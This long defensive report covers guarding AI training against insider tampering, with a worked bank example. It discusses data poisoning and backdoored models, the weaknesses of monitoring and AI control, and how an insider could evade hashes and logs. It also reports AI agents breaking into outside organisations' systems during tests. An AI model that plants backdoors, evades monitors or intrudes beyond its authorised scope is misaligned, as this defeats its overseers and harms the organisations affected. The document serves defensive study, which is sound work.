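Very small teams can find serious weaknesses if they have a narrow task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in March 2026 that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported a similar exercise at OpenAI, in which two people found new vulnerabilities over three weeks.

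A broad investigation needs more people. Three outside researchers investigated after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the researchers had six days on site and so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

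The bank could begin with a team of three or four people, enough to cover absences and check each other's work, though no formula gives the right size. A team that is too small will leave some steps of the threat model unguarded, and the bank should record which ones. A larger team covers more steps but also creates more insiders.

### Reporting line and access

If the team reports to the project manager, it will get quick answers from someone who knows the system. But the manager also decides the team's promotions, and may be the attacker or simply want to release on time. The head of security has less at stake in the release date, but may not understand how training can corrupt a model. A chief executive can settle disputes immediately, but could also suppress a finding. A board committee can overrule the chief executive, but it may meet only a few times a year, too rarely to help when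 the team needs to stop a training run the same day.

The bank could combine these arrangements by having the team report to the head of security day to day while giving it the right to contact the board committee without anyone's permission. The committee should also have to approve any dismissal from the team or cut to its budget, because team members are less likely to raise concerns if they could be fired for it.

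Access to the data and weights involves a similar trade-off. If team members must request each file, fewer people can leak or alter the model. But the request may alert the culprit, and whoever grants it can choose what the team sees. Permanent access avoids both problems but makes every team member a possible attacker. The bank can reduce that danger by letting the team read the data and weights but not change them, and by having a different group review the team's access logs.

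Outside experts need the same precautions. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, which worked only for public models, and had later probed its systems. METR believed the attackers had obtained no sensitive information.

### How teams lose force

A company can weaken a team without abolishing it, most easily by denying it computing time. In 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the Superalignment team's problem over four years. It disbanded the team in May 2024, and the team's leaders, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, left. According to The Hindu's *ChapGPT-maker OpenAI partners with AI Safety Institute*, Leike wrote that his team had not received the promised computing power because the company was focused on launching products. OpenAI told Bloomberg at the time that it was integrating the group more deeply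 into its other research.

Later that summer, Altman reaffirmed that at least 20% of OpenAI's computing resources would go to safety measures, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. That may be a larger commitment than the original pledge, but outsiders can't easily check it because the company decides what counts as a safety measure. A safety team can check a promise of a fixed number of processor hours each month, in an account that only the team can use.

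The other common weakness is that the team has no power to stop anything. A team that can only advise is inexpensive and causes few quarrels, but managers can ignore it whenever a deadline is close. A permanent veto is much stronger, but the team may rarely dare to use it, and a saboteur on the team could use it to wreck the project.

The safety team could have the authority to pause a run for two days. A named executive would then have to sign a written order to restart it and send the board a copy. Suppose two idle days would cost a bank $20,000 and a corrupted assistant would cost its customers $1 million. If the pause would prevent the whole loss, it is worth the money whenever the chance of a real attack is above 2%. A project manager whose budget covers the $20,000 will probably demand much stronger evidence, which is a reason to leave the decision to someone else.

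Companies can also withdraw promises about pausing. In 2024 Anthropic's policy was to delay the release of any model that came close to certain dangerous capabilities until it had measures to contain the risk. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, warned Mint that without hard constraints "it is easy to do motivated reasoning" about staying in the race. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This condition makes the company's safety rule depend on its rivals, and the rule will seldom apply in a close race. There is some reason for the condition, because a careful company that stops alone may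 only hand the lead to a careless one.

An organisation may also assign staff to security only after an incident, as happened in 1988. Anthropic moved engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in 2026, but only after its models had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests.

### In-house, shared and outside teams

Only an in-house team can watch a project every day. It knows who normally edits the data and can intervene within minutes, but its members depend on the organisation for their salaries and may share their colleagues' assumptions.

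Several organisations can share a team, as internet sites did with the one at Carnegie Mellon. CAISI and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, already do some of this for AI developers. A shared team can warn all its members about an attack on one of them, and it gives a small bank expertise the bank could not afford alone. But the team has less time for each member, and companies may hesitate to show their weaknesses to a team that also works with competitors.

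Outside evaluators are harder to intimidate, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report that those who test for dangerous capabilities often have limited time, information and access to the model, which makes their work less rigorous. They note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means.

How outsiders use their access also matters. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, distinguishes confirmatory assessments, which check whether a developer did its own tests properly, from robustness assessments, which use independent methods. Confirmatory assessments are weak against tampering. If the culprit helped design the bank's tests, an outsider could confirm that employees ran every test correctly and still miss the harm.

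Outsiders can challenge a company's reasoning in public. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed little catastrophic risk from automating AI research. Anthropic planned changes to its report in response, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which took those changes into account, still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample. An employee could have made the same criticism, but would probably not have been free to publish it.

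CDT (2025), a US civil-liberties organisation, advises matching an assessor's independence to the purpose of the assessment. By that principle, the bank should guard its data with its own staff, use a shared team to learn about new attacks, and give the final audit to someone the project's managers cannot appoint or dismiss.

### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside expert who works inside a company with access similar to an employee's. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let such evaluators in, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The two companies have carried out these pledges very differently.

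Anthropic first chose the consulting firm Accenture. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays for this work and already had a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, and Accenture does not appear to meet that standard.

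METR is more independent. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had received company computers, office space and access to internal tools (CNA, *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*). According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, though it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Other evaluators have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's approval before publishing.

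Anthropic compared the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs used the same comparison to argue that six people can't audit a frontier developer, since large banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established procedure. He has a point about coverage, but six people who are free to choose where they look can still deter an insider who doesn't know what they will examine.

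OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The blogger thezvi welcomed the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but concluded that they fell well short of Altman's promise. The table compares their terms with METR's terms at Anthropic.

| Assessor and company | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture |
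| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months; OpenAI selects the staff whom Apollo may interview |
| METR at OpenAI | Unwanted behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from scores for its actions | One training run, with access to be agreed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results about internal-only models |
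| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Under Apollo's publication terms, OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and if OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo may report the refusal. But none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which thezvi regards as the main purpose of an embedded evaluator.

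OpenAI calls these agreements a first phase and intends to give Transluce broader access in early 2027. Apollo's four months would run until about March if they began at signature, so it is not yet clear what these groups can uncover with this kind of access. METR has since published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report, but it was already reviewing such reports before its staff started working inside the company.

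### The White House accord and the Illinois audits

On 29 September 2026, the heads or senior executives of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of protection: internal controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks those controls and fixes any problems, an independent external auditor, and a board committee. The committee oversees both the internal and the external reports, according to CBS News' *With new Democratic Congress incoming*.

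This is a reasonable outline for a preventive safety team, since it separates the people who run the controls from those who check them. But the accord is voluntary. On 4 October President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, but El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found nothing in the initial announcements that gave it a role in enforcing the accord. The force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, around the start of February 2027. The accord has had at least some influence on company behaviour. OpenAI cited its commitments under the accord when it announced its four assessors, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

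Illinois has gone further by making audits compulsory. Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026, and Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026) explains its main duties. The strictest duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. From 2028 they must publish a safety framework that covers how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes by people inside or outside the company. An independent third party must audit their compliance every year. New York's law requires only one audit, when a developer becomes large enough to qualify, according to NPR Illinois' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

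The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $3 million per violation, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. For a company just above the revenue threshold, that is at most 0.6% of annual revenue, so a bad audit may do more damage through publicity than through fines. TechNet, an industry group, objected that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without national standards. That is a fair objection, though auditors can check some things objectively, such as whether one employee can alter a checkpoint alone.

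Congress could still change these duties before they begin. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would have barred states from imposing new audit obligations on AI developers. On 19 November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, released a summary of a revised version that would preserve more protective state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the full text by the end of November. Speakers at a panel on 1 December still disagreed about whether federal law should override the states, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

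### When the threat is the leadership

All these arrangements are weakest when the leaders want to corrupt the model. Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's models could work against their developers' intentions. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that the accord's auditors are to assess whether systems work as their designers intended. Illinois requires protection against *unauthorised* changes to the weights. If a chief executive ordered engineers to make a model secretly loyal to him, the model would be working as its designer intended, and he would have authorised the change.

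An organisation can close part of this gap by defining authorisation more strictly. The bank could accept a change to the assistant's purpose only if the board committee has a written record of it, whoever orders it. It could also require two people from different departments to approve any change to the weights, and keep a copy of the logs with an outside custodian so that the chief executive can't erase them. He could still pressure both approvers, but he would need more accomplices and would leave more evidence.

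Staff must also be able to tell someone outside his control. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had violated policies on handling sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whoever is right about the dismissals, frightened employees are less likely to tell an evaluator where to look. A company can avoid such disputes by agreeing in advance what its staff may share with evaluators. Anthropic has done this with METR, and its employees may treat METR's team much like colleagues who work on the same risks.

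From 2028 the Illinois law will also require large developers to provide anonymous internal reporting channels and will forbid retaliation, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026). An internal channel is useful for reporting a corrupt manager, but much less useful when the chief executive is corrupt and controls the people who read the reports. The bank should therefore send reports to the board committee and to its outside auditor at the same time.

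If the founder also controls the board, the project has become a hostile developer, and its safety team has no one to appeal to within the company. The team's members can refuse to take part, preserve the evidence and go to a regulator or prosecutor. They will do that more readily if they know before training starts whom to call and what legal protection they have.

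## Protecting the training process with cybersecurity methods

The first practical job of the bank's safety team is to make sure nobody can change the assistant's data, code or weights without leaving a record. Most of the methods for this come from ordinary computer security. *Security Mindset*, an essay by someone who has attacked and defended computer systems professionally since 2000, gives the main reason to start early: a system has only the security features that somebody designed into it.

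*A Lifecycle Approach to AI Risk Reduction* (Kangeter, 2024) divides the life of an AI system into seven stages, from data collection to monitoring after release. The table below uses a shorter sequence for the bank's assistant.

| Stage | What the bank has to protect | How someone could tamper with it | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Customer conversations and the record of their source | Adding or altering conversations | Provenance records and hashes |
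| Filtering data | The program that removes bad records | Swapping in a weaker filter | Two approvals, and planted test records |
| Training | Code, settings and checkpoints | Running unapproved code, or replacing a checkpoint | Restricted access, logs and signed checkpoints |
| Testing | The link between the test results and the model | Testing one model and releasing another | The model's hash in the audit report |
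| Release | The weights and the assistant's standing instructions | Replacing either one | Two approvals, and regular checks of the running copy |

### Hashes, logs and signatures

A provenance record shows where data came from and who has changed it since. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording the URL and collection time of text from the web, and which model wrote any AI-generated text.

A cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from a file, makes it possible to check whether such a record has changed. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. With a common 256-bit hash, the chance that an altered file happens to have the same hash as the original is about 1 in 10⁷⁷. By hashing each record separately, the bank can find the one that changed. Each hash takes up 32 bytes, so the hashes for a million records take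 up only 32 megabytes.

The bank also needs a log that nobody can quietly edit. In a tamper-evident log, each entry's hash depends on the hash before it. If eᵢ is the text of entry i and H is the hash function, the program computes

hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁).

Someone who rewrites entry 40 changes h₄₀ and every later hash. If they control the log, they can recompute all of these hashes, but the last one will then differ from any copy that someone else saved before the change. An outside custodian who holds such a copy can use it to check the whole history.

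To protect the checkpoints, the training program hashes each one and signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the file hasn't changed since. Banerjee and Aarne consider signing the most promising defence against a model swap, in which an attacker trains a corrupted model separately and puts it in place of the real one. The bank has to guard the secret key, because anyone who steals it could sign any file.

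These checks work best on files that should stay the same. The weights change constantly during training, so there is no fixed hash to compare them with. Once the model is released, the bank can regularly check that the running copy matches the approved one. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that it had built a prototype for checking that a model's output comes from a specific set of weights. While developing it, the company began signing all the text that passes between its models and other internal systems. The signatures revealed one "extremely rare, benign integrity glitch". This is the company's own account and did not involve an attack, but it suggests that the method can find rare faults in a working system.

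### Limiting and watching insiders

Least privilege means giving each person and program only the access their job requires. The employee who prepares the bank's training records can propose changes but can't write to the approved dataset. The training program can read the dataset but not edit it, and the person who starts a training run can't approve the data for it.

The rule has to cover contractors too. In April 2026 an outside tip alerted Anthropic that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get an access key. They had used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the route stayed open for several weeks, though Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes of learning about it. Nobody took any model weights,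 but data-labelling companies help prepare training data, and a similar flaw in a system that let contractors edit that data would create an opportunity for tampering.

When someone does need to make a change, the system should require a second person's approval before accepting it. That person should see the change itself, not a summary, and should not report to its author. Banerjee and Aarne would apply the same rule to changes to the filters that remove bad data. They suggest planting records that a filter should catch. If those get through, someone may have weakened the filter. They also suggest dividing knowledge of the filters among several teams so that no ordinary insider understands them all. They concede that this slows the work and concentrates power in the few people who still see everything.

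Insider-risk measures deal with the person behind the change, and include background checks before hiring, removing access promptly when someone leaves, and looking for unusual activity. Anthropic aims to reach an "eyes on everything" state by 1 January 2027, with central records of all its critical development work and AI that searches them for suspicious behaviour by people or other AI systems. A commentary on the company's risk assessment, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that in August 2026 offline monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters.

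Heavy monitoring can also be misused. An executive could search the logs that a safety team uses to find saboteurs and identify an employee who talked to a regulator. The bank could require anyone who searches the logs for a named employee to record a reason, and let the board committee review those searches.

### One altered record

Suppose the bank has approved a million customer conversations for training. In record 48,113, an adviser tells an elderly customer to compare the fees of several funds. On Tuesday night the employee gets into the storage system and changes the reply so that it recommends his own fund. One altered record probably wouldn't affect the assistant, but it could be a trial run.

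Before the run starts on Wednesday, the training program hashes every record and compares the hashes with the list that two people approved on Monday. Record 48,113 doesn't match, so the program stops and alerts the data manager and the safety team. The storage log shows which account made the change and when, and the approval system contains no request for it. Monday's backup has the original wording. The safety team still has to find out whether the employee made the change or somebody else used his password.

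He might be more likely to succeed by following the rules. If he submits the edit as a correction and a hurried colleague approves it, the bank will hash the new version and everything will match. The hash only confirms that the record is the one people approved, not that they should have approved it. The approval record is more useful evidence because it names both people and keeps the old and new wording, but somebody has to read it, so the safety team could reread a random sample of approved edits each week.

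He could also alter the conversation before it reaches the dataset, and then even the first hash would match the altered version. The bank could discover this only by comparing the record with the call centre's copy.

Suppose the culprit is the administrator who runs the storage system. She can change the record, replace its hash in the approved list and delete the log entry. If she also controls the signing key, she can sign the new list, so on Wednesday all the bank's internal checks pass and training begins.

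An administrator can't alter a copy that someone else holds. Suppose the log includes a hash of the approved list, and the system sends the latest log hash to an outside custodian every hour. If the administrator alters Monday's log entries on Tuesday night, the custodian already has Monday's hash. When the custodian requests the log and recomputes that hash, the result doesn't match the custodian's copy. The custodian reports this to the safety team and the board committee, not to the administrator's department.

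She could avoid this by making the change before the first copy leaves the bank, or by switching off the hourly message. The bank should therefore send each important entry immediately and treat a missing message as an alarm.

### Keeping old checkpoints

Auditors who find nothing in a model today might find something in two years, because researchers are still developing tools for examining weights. The bank can use those future tools on today's model only if it keeps the checkpoints. It should also keep the training data. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, auditors who searched a model for a planted goal succeeded only when they had both its weights and its training data.

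A series of checkpoints can also show when a behaviour first appeared. If it is absent from checkpoint 12 but present in checkpoint 13, investigators can focus on the records the model learned from between the two, and the bank can restart training from checkpoint 12.

Banerjee and Aarne would like developers to save a checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights, at every training step, along with the data and settings that produced it, but they expect storage to become a major bottleneck. For a model with 8 billion weights at two bytes each, a checkpoint takes up 16 gigabytes, and an ordinary disk can hold a hundred of them. A model with a trillion weights needs 2 terabytes per checkpoint, so saving 100,000 steps would take 200 petabytes. A developer training a model that large could save checkpoints at intervals and keep enough information to repeat the training between them. Repeating it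 would give imperfect evidence of what happened the first time, since two runs with the same data don't normally produce exactly the same weights.

Each saved checkpoint is another file an attacker could steal. The bank should encrypt its archive, keep it disconnected from the network and store the hashes separately.

### RAND's security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, draws on interviews with more than thirty experts. It lists 38 methods that could help someone steal a model's weights and defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers each would probably stop.

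| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login and an access log |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights only on servers, and a log of every sensitive interaction |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A restricted interface to the weights, approval by several people, and two independent layers of security |
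| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, and four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for weights outside production use, and eight independent layers |

The step from SL2 to SL3 matters for the bank because RAND leaves insiders out of the SL2 threat model, although it calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

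The experts agreed less about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 was enough to stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about whether a developer must cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens. RAND concluded that SL5 was "currently not possible".

The framework covers theft but not tampering, and this affects which of its measures are worth copying. Suppose a developer limits outgoing data to 1 megabyte per second. Stealing 2 terabytes of weights would then take 23 days, giving defenders time to notice. At typical length, the 250 poisoned documents in the experiments by Souly and colleagues would total a little over a megabyte. A saboteur could upload that much in a couple of seconds, and a limit on outgoing data would not slow the upload. Access controls, approvals and logs help against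 both thieves and saboteurs. In a policy framework, Anthropic (2026) counts both the theft and the malicious modification of weights as critical safety incidents.

*Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that AI companies don't publicly state which RAND security level they have reached, and that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their laptops. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at roughly SL3, but this is an outsider's estimate. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced stronger protection for the company's weights, but "AI Safety Level 3" is a level on Anthropic's own scale and is different from RAND's SL3. According to Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company recommends a higher standard for the industry as a whole, naming SL4 and calling for protection against insiders up to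 and including the chief executive.

Nobody in these sources claims to have reached SL5. By October 2026 Anthropic had built prototype environments to measure how much extreme security would slow its work, but it had not focused on equally strong physical security. In May it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. It aims to harden its systems more broadly by 1 July 2027. Outside Anthropic, a first revision of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared in May 2026, and Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national programme to reach the level, which he helped to define at RAND.

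### Where the comparison with software fails

Engineers can compare two versions of a program and see which lines changed, but two model checkpoints saved an hour apart may differ in nearly every weight, and nobody can tell from the weights which differences came from a bad training record. A checkpoint may therefore already be corrupt when it is signed, and a valid signature shows only that nobody has altered the file since then.

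Engineers can also prove some properties of software. In *Assurance Requires Formal Proofs, Which Are Provably Impossible*, a discussion of *Security Mindset*, one contributor explains that a checking program can confirm that some programs are secure and flag others as uncertain. Such a proof requires an exact definition of the property being proved, and nobody has one for "not secretly loyal to anyone".

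Hidden behaviour in a model is also harder to remove than malicious code. A programmer can delete a malicious line and rebuild the program, but a developer who trains a model further on clean data may not know afterwards whether the behaviour has gone or only become rarer. Banerjee and Aarne write that later training can suppress the obvious signs of political bias while subtler patterns persist. Returning to a checkpoint saved before the tampering is more reliable, if investigators know when it began.

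Approval by two people also assumes that a careful reader can recognise a bad record. Banerjee and Aarne describe several findings that undermine this assumption. In "subliminal learning", a model with some trait writes data unrelated to the trait, and a second model trained on this data acquires the trait anyway, but only if both models descend from the same base model. In the Phantom Transfer experiment, an AI reviewer failed to remove the poisoned records even though it had an exact description of the attack. Researchers have also produced a backdoor in a model whose training data contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

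A second reader could approve every one of those records in good faith. Provenance still helps, because the bank can exclude everything from an untrusted model without finding anything wrong with the text.

The history of software security suggests that people will be slow to absorb this. One contributor to the same discussion, who wrote *Security Mindset*, recalls that the industry took a long time to learn the correct fix for a common flaw in websites. Another contributor replies that at least a few people knew that fix from the beginning, which is not true of AI alignment.

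### The AI integrity paper and its proposed exercises

Banerjee and Aarne, whose *AI Integrity* the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy published, sort the available defences into four approaches.

- **Infrastructure security** tries to prevent tampering through restricted access, logs and protection of the weights.
- **Data auditing** looks for poisoned records and tries to trace a model's behaviour back to the examples that caused it.
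- **Model auditing** searches the finished model for signs of tampering.
- **AI control** starts from the assumption that the model may be corrupt, so it limits what the model can do and monitors it in use.

The bank would need all four approaches. Its limit on the transfers the assistant can propose is a simple form of AI control that would protect customers even if the other three failed.

Banerjee and Aarne judge all four methods to be "significantly underdeveloped", AI control most of all, and doubt that market incentives alone will fund the necessary work. This is an expert judgement, not a measurement, and it fits some of the methods better than others. Hashes and signatures are mature, but developers lack a way to apply them to an enormous training run without slowing everyone down. This is much less of a problem for a bank with a small model. Detecting harmful records that look harmless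 is a research problem for everyone. Public evidence isn't enough to establish how well the defences work, partly because victims are reluctant to reveal that someone compromised their systems, as Banerjee points out.

Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to fund regular red-team exercises at frontier companies to find weaknesses before a real attacker does. They cite the precedent of Eligible Receiver 97, a classified exercise in 1997 in which a National Security Agency team simulated attacks on military networks and critical infrastructure using only publicly available tools. The exercise showed that the defences were inadequate, and Banerjee and Aarne credit its findings with starting the process that eventually led to US Cyber Command.

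The proposal has two parts, because few teams are expert in both espionage and machine learning. Intelligence agencies would try to break into the systems that hold training data and run the training. Private security companies would start with access and try to corrupt a model on a replica of the training system, since an attack on a real run could ruin it. The attackers would have every advantage in the first round and fewer in each later round, which would show how much protection a company needs before its defenders start to win.

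One or two companies would volunteer for a pilot, and two or three more would join in the second year. By the third year, the government could require developers with large federal contracts to take part. The results would be classified, but participants would receive anonymised lessons.

Splitting the exercise makes it easier to staff, but could miss attacks that require both kinds of skill, as CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent did. Banerjee and Aarne are unsure whether a replica is realistic enough, or how to test poisoning during pretraining, since later training may erase the effect. Intelligence agencies also need oversight, because a government might itself want a secretly loyal model. A company should therefore give visiting teams temporary access and log everything they do.

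### Open and closed development

In 2016, Pistono and Yampolskiy claimed that secrecy favours malicious projects, but they were writing about source code. A modern AI project also has weights, which anyone can alter once they are published. Kangeter treats malicious use as a risk that increases with openness. Pistono and Yampolskiy are right that secrecy helps malicious projects hide, but it doesn't follow that publishing more always reduces the opportunity for malice.

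A customer such as a bank can check a model more thoroughly if its weights are open. The bank can download the weights, let its auditors examine them, and keep a fixed copy that nobody can replace remotely. If it rents a closed model over the internet, it has to trust the developer about which weights are running, and its auditors can usually only ask the model questions. Published training data and code would also let outsiders look for sabotage, including sabotage ordered by the developer's own leaders. However, developers of open-weight models often withhold their training data, and the weights alone don't show what happened during training.

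One argument against openness is that nobody can recall published weights. RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model that is already public. Publishing the data filters would also help attackers, who could test poisoned records against them until some got through. Banerjee and Aarne want to keep the filters confidential for this reason. That departs from Kerckhoffs' principle, but a filter that catches most bad records is much easier to evade than a good cipher is to break, and knowing the filter's rules helps attackers evade it.

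A closed project can still leak. By 2024, RAND knew of at least one leading model that had leaked irreversibly. Know-how is even harder to contain than weights because, as RAND observes in a later report on algorithmic insights, it is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads.

A developer can get much of the benefit of openness without publishing its model's weights. Independent auditors can inspect the training process under a confidentiality agreement. The developer can also publish hashes of its datasets and checkpoints. The hashes don't reveal the contents, but if a prosecutor asks for a dataset three years later, they can be used to check whether the developer has altered it. The public still has to trust the auditors. If a model is too weak to do much harm, whoever uses it, the developer can publish everything and let people check for themselves.

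## Planning and running a red-team exercise

The bank now has hashes, approvals and logs, but it doesn't know whether anyone would notice a saboteur in time. It can find out by authorising a red team to act as one. Much of the work comes before the attack, because nobody can interpret the result unless the organisers have already decided whom the red team is imitating and what counts as catching it.

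### Planning the exercise

The organisers should start with a specific question that could have an unwelcome answer. The bank could ask whether its safety team would notice altered customer conversations before training begins. This is better than asking "Is our training process secure?", which is too broad for any exercise to settle. If the team would miss the altered conversations, the bank knows which controls to repair.

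Next they choose the adversary. According to Fabian and Rosenblatt, Google's AI red team first defines who the attacker is, what they can do and what they want, then works out how they would proceed. The bank can take these details from its threat model, which describes an employee who prepares training records and wants elderly customers' money. The red team should then act only as that employee could. If its members borrow an administrator's password to save time, they are testing the bank against a different attacker.

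The red team's access should match the adversary's:

- An outsider has public information and whatever they can reach over the internet.
- A customer can also use the finished assistant.
- A fine-tuning customer can train a private copy of the model further on their own data, so testers with this access can learn how easily someone could strip out its safeguards.
- An insider can reach some of the data, code or weights before release.

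A red team with too little access can give false reassurance. If it spends three weeks failing to get into the bank's network, it hasn't tested the bank's data reviewers. Fabian and Crisp (2023), in *Why Red Teams Play a Central Role in Helping Organizations Secure AI*, point out that some attacks on AI require internal access, so only an insider or someone who has already broken in could carry them out. The bank can give the red team an employee's account on the first day, as long as nobody later describes the result as a successful attack from outside.

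A red team works under written rules about what it may do. Google's team may attack only systems, services and devices that Google's parent company, Alphabet, owns and manages. Its members may not bribe, coerce or threaten anyone. They may not touch real customer data even when they find a flaw that would expose it, so they attack synthetic accounts instead. A real attacker might well bribe a reviewer, and an exercise that bans bribery will miss that threat. The rules should also name someone who can stop the exercise at any time, and specify how the red team will contain whatever it makes.

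The organisers also have to define success before the exercise starts. The bank could give the red team a point for each altered record that is still in the dataset when training begins and that nobody has reported. The blue team would get credit only for identifying the specific record, because nobody can remove it knowing only that something looks odd. The organisers can put this definition and the list of planned changes in a file and leave its hash with the outside custodian, so that nobody can change either one later without being detected.

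The budget of people, days, computing power and money should roughly match what the adversary could commit. If two people fail to corrupt the data in three weeks, that is fairly good evidence that a dishonest employee would fail too, but almost no evidence that a foreign intelligence service would.

### The run, the score and the debrief

The bank has to decide how much to tell the blue team. Defenders who know the dates will be unusually alert, but if nobody in security knows, someone may call the police. The bank could announce that an exercise will take place within the next three months, and give the details to one controller who belongs to neither team.

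Google's red-teamers keep a detailed, auditable log of everything they do, which protects both the systems and the red-teamers. The log also helps the blue team tell the exercise from a real attack, and afterwards the two teams can use it to work out what the defenders missed.

To score the exercise, the controller compares the log with the blue team's reports. The score should also count false alarms, since a team could find every altered record by reporting the whole dataset. It should include the time each discovery took, because the bank may have to retrain the model completely if a correct report arrives after training has started.

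In the debrief, both teams go through the missed changes one by one. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, call for "blameless transparency" about blind spots and bad assumptions. If the bank punishes the reviewer who approved an altered record, reviewers in the next exercise will have a reason to hide their mistakes. After the debrief, the findings go to the people who can fix the problems, with a deadline for each fix.

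### Four kinds of exercise

People use "red-teaming" for several activities that reveal different threats.

| Kind of exercise | What people do | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion | Staff talk through an invented attack, step by step | Gaps in authority, such as a training run that nobody may stop | Whether the technical controls work |
| Test of the organisation's systems | The red team tries to change data, code or weights, often on a replica | Tampering, theft and careless approvals | Behaviour that the model learned earlier |
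| Human probing of a model | People try to draw harmful output from it | Misuse by customers, and harms nobody had thought of | Behaviour with a trigger that nobody tries |
| Automated probing of a model | A program sends many prompts, and usually another program scores the answers | Known weaknesses, and how often they appear | Harms that the scoring program can't recognise |

A discussion is the cheapest of these exercises and the only safe way to rehearse some attacks. The bank can't stage a realistic bribe, and a red team can't reasonably take over the chief executive's office. But in an afternoon the board committee can work through what would happen if the chief executive ordered a secret change to the assistant, and it may discover that every report would go through his own staff.

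Testers who only prompt a finished model will learn little about tampering during training. The backdoored models that Souly and colleagues trained behaved normally until the trigger appeared. If a trigger is two words long and each word comes from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 100 million possible phrases. A program that tries a million different phrases has a 1% chance of finding the trigger, and a longer trigger would make the search impractical.

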